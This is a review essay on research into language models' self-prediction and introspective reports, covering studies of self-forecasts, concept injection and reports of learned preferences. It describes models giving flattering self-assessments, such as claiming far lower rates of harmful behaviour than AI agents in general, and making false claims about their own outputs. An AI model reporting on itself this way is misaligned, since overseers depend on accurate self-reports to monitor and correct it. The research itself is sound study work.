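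On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the study did not control for similarity, and its table of scores is less favourable. Self-prediction averages 64.2%, and five of the ten models in the table score higher.

Models' explanations of their judgements provide more evidence for an advantage. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then tried to predict each model's judgement of a similar case. Reading the explanation eliminated between 11% and 37% of their errors. Explanations by a different model that had reached the same judgement helped less, even if that model was stronger.

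Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but it may instead reflect a model's general opinions. If a model treats age as very important in heart disease, its explanation is likely to mention age and its next judgement is likely to depend on it. The explanation can then be useful even if the model has no access to how it reached the first judgement.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and hit the men.

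### What models say about their habits

Developers often want to ask a broader question, such as how often a model gives in to pressure from users. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their measured behaviour in nine tests, including tests of giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. It covered 12 models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately. Each test checked whether a model could predict the situations in which it would show the behaviour more often. The results are given as correlations, where 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 means that they don't track it at all.

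| What the answering model sees | Whom the question is about | Average correlation with the target model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| a description of the situation | itself | 0.04 |
| a description of the situation | capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| the exact test questions | itself | 0.24 |
| the exact test questions | capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| the exact test questions | other models, each answering about itself | 0.35 |

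So asking a model about itself in particular didn't help. The average *behaviour* of the other models predicted its behaviour better than any of these answers did, with a correlation of 0.53. Some models did behave distinctively, especially in the tests of whether they followed company policy, so there were differences that accurate self-predictions could have captured.

Naming the model did make its answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be, on average, 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any school subject. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

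Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A model may therefore have learned to write "I don't give in to pressure" even if the sentence has little connection to what it does when a user pushes back. Showing a model the record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model shown the same record reached 0.28.

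Other results look much better. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, each in three wordings, then gave them the requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.9%. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 80.0%, mainly because it answered many requests it had predicted it would refuse.

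These figures don't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's. Gondil's requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, so someone who knows how AI assistants usually behave could predict many of the answers. Gondil did not ask other models to make the same predictions, so the experiment can't separate that general knowledge from knowledge of a particular model.

### Does a model know what it can solve?

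To predict whether it will solve a problem, a model needs to judge the problem's difficulty as well as its own ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, which left 87.

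The model's forecasts for these problems averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them (10.3%). Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), was 0.351. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could therefore start with the problems that have the highest forecasts, without treating the percentages as accurate.

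The model chose these problems because it predicted it could solve them, so the list probably contained many of its overestimates. Its forecasts might be more accurate on problems that someone else picked. Since no other model made forecasts for the same list, we can't tell whether the useful ranking came from self-knowledge or from knowledge of the mathematics.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to separate the two. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations as it read the question. They trained other classifiers to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of the questions, so information about one model's success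 was usually information about the other's too.

The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, but still none for mathematics. This restriction puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong answer, so the 5% is not a fair measure of how much better a model would do on ordinary questions. But it suggests that some activations carry information specific to one model, perhaps about whether it has found a fact in memory. The classifiers don't test whether the model can put that information into words.

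### Training and computation

Training can improve self-prediction, but it can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and found that the improved predictions partly described the models as they had been before fine-tuning. The improvement also didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

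In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this problem for questions about a single prompt. They trained a model to state how its answer would change if, for instance, someone removed a hint from the prompt. The correct answers in the training data described the original model, and a penalty kept the model's behaviour from drifting far during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different answers, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its answers fitted the old behaviour better.

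Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched what it now did 35.4% of the time and what it had done before 21.7% of the time, although this training included no questions about the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason why models can predict their answer to a single prompt more easily than their general habits. When a model reads a prompt, the forward pass can compute the answer it would give, and training can teach the model to report something about that answer. A habit such as giving in to 30% of objections is a pattern across thousands of conversations, and no single forward pass computes it.

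The length of the answer matters for a related reason. Binder and colleagues' models had to predict without first writing out any reasoning. They could predict a letter in a short answer, but they did no better than the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A model writes a review piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so it probably can't simulate the whole review before predicting its sentiment. It could still predict correctly if, for example, it praised every film.

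If the model is allowed to reason in writing, it can draft the review first and then describe the draft. This may work well, but an outsider who can run the model can do the same, so success would not show privileged access.

Naphade and colleagues think GPT-5.2 can predict the result of long reasoning without doing the reasoning. They had it reason about ethical dilemmas and recorded how often it chose each side. They then asked it to choose without reasoning and, separately, to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were.

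Naphade and colleagues say that this "definitively shows" access to long-term behaviour, which is too strong. Their measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If the reasoned choices split evenly, an immediate answer that gives 99% to one side has about seven times the divergence of one that gives it 80%. Asking for a prediction might therefore reduce the divergence just by making the model more hesitant. It might also make the model consider the dilemma more carefully, as Naphade and colleagues conjecture.

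### A ceiling from randomness

A model that knows its own answer probabilities exactly can still mispredict its answers. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its best single prediction is "cat", which is right 60% of the time. Varying its prediction would not improve on this, because its accuracy would be a weighted average of 60%, 30% and 10%. For example, if it chose its prediction at random with the same probabilities as its answers, it would be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

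This assumes that the random choices in the two conversations are independent. The ceiling has nothing to do with self-reference, since an outside observer faces it too. It does depend on the question. If the task is to predict the animal's second letter, the best answer is "a", which is right 70% of the time because it covers both "cat" and "bat". If developers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable word, the ceiling rises to 100%.

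The ceiling helps to explain Gondil's results on borderline requests. Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 98.8% of the time for requests it almost always answered, but only 77.8% of the time for those it refused in 20% to 40% of cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.0%. Always predicting "I will answer" would be right 60% to 80% of the time for the second group, so the low scores don't show that the models misjudged their own tendencies. However, some of the variation came from differences in wording, and a model that knew how it reacted to each wording could have scored higher than that strategy would.

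A model may also be wrong about how random it is. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of random choices, reviews earlier studies in which models could describe a probability distribution but failed to follow it. For example, a model might correctly state that a fair coin lands heads half the time and then write "heads" in 80 of 100 simulated tosses. If it had predicted that it would write "heads" 50 times, it would have been off by 30.

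### Writing and scoring the questions

A good test question is about behaviour that the answer cannot influence. Both possible answers to "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" are wrong, as they were for the household robot. With "Which colour will you name in your next message?", the model can make any prediction come true by repeating the colour. A better question is "If a new conversation contained only the request 'Name a colour', which colour would you name?" The researcher then has to start that conversation without the prediction, which for an agent includes removing it from any notes or memory files. To check for leaks, the researcher can compare the results with runs in which nobody had asked for a prediction.

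Binder and colleagues ask a model to predict a property of its output, such as the second letter, because a model asked to predict the output itself could ignore the word "suppose" in the question and just respond to the prompt. The property also shouldn't be one that any capable model can work out. Every capable model would answer 9 × 4 with 36, so we learn nothing about a particular model when it correctly predicts that its second digit would be 6.

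The question should state the conditions of the later run, including the temperature, the tools and the time for reasoning. ChatGPT's forecasts about the conjectures are harder to interpret because the later attempts had no fixed budget. The outcome also has to be clear. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15. They exclude the cases in between, along with details that change after a trivial rewording, such as whether a story's heroine is called Sarah or Anna. This makes the scores more reliable, but a researcher testing whether a model can predict that its behaviour is unstable should keep such cases and ask for probabilities.

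For single-answer predictions, accuracy means little unless it is compared with a baseline and a ceiling. Suppose always giving the most common answer would score 50%, and the model's randomness limits any prediction method to 80%. A score of 65% is then halfway between the baseline and the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, researchers have to run each prompt many times. To support a claim of privileged access, they also have to compare the model with other models that have the same information and training, preferably including a nearly identical one.

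A model that gives probabilities can get a better (lower) Brier score by admitting uncertainty. In the animal example, a forecast of 60% for "cat" has an average score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.40. *Blind Spots* (2026) applies this score to computer tasks, comparing the average of five forecasts made before the model starts each task with the results of repeated attempts. It also reports overconfidence, as the average forecast minus the average success rate. Researchers should also report how well the forecasts rank the tasks, because a model that is 50 points too confident about every task can still rank them correctly.

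## What limits language models' reports of their internal states?

State reports are claims a model makes about its inner workings, such as "I am thinking about bread" or "I care more about noise than price when I compare washing machines". Researchers can check them by measuring or changing the model's activations. A model can also predict what it would answer in another conversation without describing anything that happens inside it.

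### Could a theorem forbid a correct report?

Whether an activation is above 2 is a finite fact, like the contents of a memory cell. A model can report it correctly without proving it, if the activation causally influences the model's words in the right way. Gödel's theorems would not prevent a proof either, because a forward pass is a finite calculation whose result can be proved even in Robinson arithmetic.

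The diagonal construction does produce one question that a model cannot answer correctly. Suppose an activation is high exactly when the model answers "no", and a user asks, "Is that activation high as you answer?" Both "yes" and "no" are wrong, as they were for the household robot. The problem disappears if the user asks about the activation's level one word before the answer. None of the experiments below depends on such a self-referential question.

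A report also has to be selective, because a sentence can't list millions of activations, just as a small part of a memory can't store the contents of the whole.

### A report comes after the state it describes

A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, each computing new activations from those of the layer before. An operation called attention lets a layer also draw on earlier tokens. Information can therefore move only to higher layers and later tokens.

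In a model with 64 layers, a state that first arises in layer 60 can influence the next word only through layers 61 to 64, and later words can draw on it only in those same layers. The output of the last layer reaches later words only through the word that the model chose. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 60% and then wrote "cat", the calculation of the next word receives "cat" but not the 60%. The model may be able to recompute the 60% from the earlier text.

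Writing a report also creates new states. A model could go on to describe the activations that arose while it was writing, but that would create more. So no report that depends on observing states can cover the whole computation that produces it. The model might correctly predict the states it hasn't observed, but that would be self-prediction. This limit exists because causes come before effects, so it would also apply to a system that couldn't do arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a model from correctly reporting any particular earlier state that can still influence its words.

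### Concept injection

Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its states by changing a state and seeing whether the report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection.

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represents "bread".
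2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and that they will do so in some trials.
3. Add the "bread" vector to the activations in one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

A trial counts as a success only if the model says it notices something before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. If it mentioned the concept first, it might read the word "bread" in its own answer and infer what had happened.

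With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes a concept affected the answer even though the model denied noticing it, as when it replied after an injection of "ocean", "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

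The question about noticing is important because, if the model were asked only what it was thinking about, the vector could make it say "bread" without any recognition of its own state. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". It might still make the model more likely to agree with anything, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

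Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, at a point where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's explanation therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, although here they led it to claim falsely that it had chosen the word.

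### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

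The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, the models sometimes guess correctly because injecting the vector for a concept, such as "bread", makes them more likely to write that word.

Two further results support them. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it still noticed almost as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

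Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes to strange questions. In one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injections more often than it made either of those claims, so the tendency doesn't explain all of its detections.

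Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much its later answer revealed about which concept they had injected. The answer revealed 1.05 bits, out of about 3.2 for a perfect answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a leftover trace of the concept could make the right word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought. The measurement is consistent with both recognition and a leftover trace.

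In the same experiment, the detection rate depended heavily on the prompt. By default, the model detected 0.3% of injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model detected 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Signs of detection were present inside the network even when its output reported no injection, but they weakened in the last layers.

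### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Certain patterns of activity, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many other patterns in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. When they reset the most important gates to their normal levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

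They also tested whether the vectors merely push the model towards "yes". If a single direction in the activations did this, a vector and its opposite could not both cause a detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led to a detection, so a single "yes" direction can't be the full explanation.

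This ability comes from a particular kind of training. Before Gemma was trained as a chatbot, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training only on good answers.

But training as a chatbot can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate test, adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Ordinary tests therefore underestimate what the network can detect.

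Many of these studies use another language model to judge the answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by injecting a concept at one of ten labelled words, or at none, and having the model pick the label. On average, three small models chose correctly in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. Injecting random vectors of the same size did not produce this result. The researchers used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also reported an injection in 37% of the trials without one.

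Zou and colleagues found that one small group of network components affects whether the model reports a change, and another affects where it locates the change. They then combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the second group's activity from an injection at another. The model usually located the change at the word where the second group's activity came from.

### Could the input explain the reports?

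In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these and similar experiments do not establish introspection. They first re-examine work by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who computed a label from a model's activations as it read each sentence. The model then saw examples of labeled sentences and had to predict the labels of new ones.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's representations of each sentence's words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did, so the model's success did not require access to its later activations. The researchers also constructed labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level achieved by always guessing the more common label.

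Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models can control their activations. But a model told to imitate sentences with a certain label can write a similar sentence, and its activations will change accordingly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model got a score computed from its activations, such as a measure of how positive they made the sentence seem. The model had to raise the score without being told what it measured.

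The final results differed in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but all the effects were small and varied between models and subjects. The experiment tested control, so the weak results do not show that models can't *report* the same states. The models also had to discover what the score measured, which may have been the main difficulty.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't show what the model detects. In the original experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which nobody changed the activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

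Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often described these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, Llama's choices were near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. So the evidence does not show that these models recognise an injection as such. They may still recognise that their state is unusual without correctly identifying the cause.

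### What counts as introspection?

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access: the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal. The other is second-order computation: the report must come from a representation about another representation. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its internal representation of the review, but people wouldn't normally call this introspection. To meet the second condition, the model would also have to represent something about that representation, such as "my judgement of this review was a guess".

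Lindsey uses a functional definition, based on what the report does and how it arises. The report must be accurate and causally depend on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the fact about its state internally before putting it into words. This last requirement is close to second-order computation, and Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) requires only accuracy and causal dependence.

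Singh and colleagues show how much the choice of definition matters with the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its output would depend on the right state. It therefore satisfies Atkinson and colleagues' definition, even though it has no representation of its own representations. Zou and colleagues take a middle position, counting the detection of an unusual state as introspective access if the report depends on that state internally and does not simply translate it into an answer.

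I think the right definition depends on what the report is for. An engineer who wants a warning when someone tampers with a model could use the threshold rule. Someone who claims that the model monitors its own thoughts needs evidence of second-order computation. Accurate reports aren't enough, because a simple rule and a genuine monitor may give the same answers. Researchers would have to show how the network produces the report.

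The obvious way to test for privileged access is to compare the model with an outside observer, such as the second model in Binder and colleagues' self-prediction experiment. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that earlier injection studies had no independent observer that read the model's visible output.

### Reporting learned preferences

Developers will usually want to know about states that arise without injections. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied how models weigh the factors in a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in size, ceiling height and three other features. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100 and used these weights to determine the choices in the training data, but never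 showed them to the models.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and those that best explained the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For models without the training, the correlation was close to zero (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats does not explain the result. They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

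The models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no choices appeared in the conversations. But training may have separately taught them to choose small flats for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth likes small flats. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment controls well for clues in the input, but note that the reports may draw on stored knowledge rather than on monitoring the decision as it happens.

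Atkinson and colleagues examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during similar training. In an early snapshot, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. In a later snapshot, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to make reports.

They then taught both versions the preferences of new characters and measured which layers mattered most. In the version with accurate reports, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the other version, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Information can't move from layer 49 back to layer 38, so Atkinson and colleagues hypothesize that a preference stored that late misses the part of the network that puts preferences into words. This hypothesis also fits the results from a smaller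 model with 40 layers, whose reports were inaccurate when training could change every layer but much better when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a single activation, such as the value of one neuron at a certain word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports were accurate for new texts. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, the reports usually did not follow the new value at all, because the models had learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from the text, as an outside observer could. For some neurons in early layers, the reports followed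 the change, with correlations of up to 0.86.

Tang and colleagues corrected much of this by overwriting the neuron with random values during training and rewarding the model for reporting those values. The reports then depended on the neuron itself and became more accurate for unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill did not transfer to neurons or layers outside the training. With a fixed amount of training data, a model could learn to report on about ten neurons, and more neurons required more data.

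Late layers remained difficult to report on, and Tang and colleagues suggest that too little of the network follows them to carry the information to the report. They also trained only the part of the model that produces the report, leaving its processing of the text unchanged. Those reports failed the overwriting test even for early layers, which suggests that a model may have no usable path from many of its neurons to its words until training creates one.

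### Access, training or test design?

A model may fail to report a state because the information never reaches the place where the answer forms, or because it arrives but the model doesn't use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two causes. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, changed its activations during one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it replied.

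Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. So the information was available long before the model could report it. The classifier also did better than chance on untrained networks with random weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task does not necessarily imply a broad ability to inspect internal computation.

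The same finished model scored only 37.7% when the researchers made the change in a different layer. A low score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of what a model can report in another.

In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model looking at an image often failed to report an injected concept. When the researchers added a vector that pushed it towards "yes", it again reported the correct concept. They had derived the vector from other concepts, so the model already had the information but had not reported it. In other trials, the model correctly identified the injected concept but described it as something visible in the image.

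*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for what it calls a pain state, an activation pattern that changes a model's behaviour. A classifier could detect the pattern where the answer forms, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, whatever the researchers asked, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. Someone relying on the model's answers would have concluded that the state was absent.

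None of these failures needs an incompleteness theorem to explain it. If a theorem ruled out some kind of correct report for every program, no prompt, added vector or further training could make a model produce one. In several of these experiments, such changes did produce correct reports. The reports that stayed inaccurate after training mostly concerned late layers, where the order of the computation better explains the failure, or neurons that the training had not covered.
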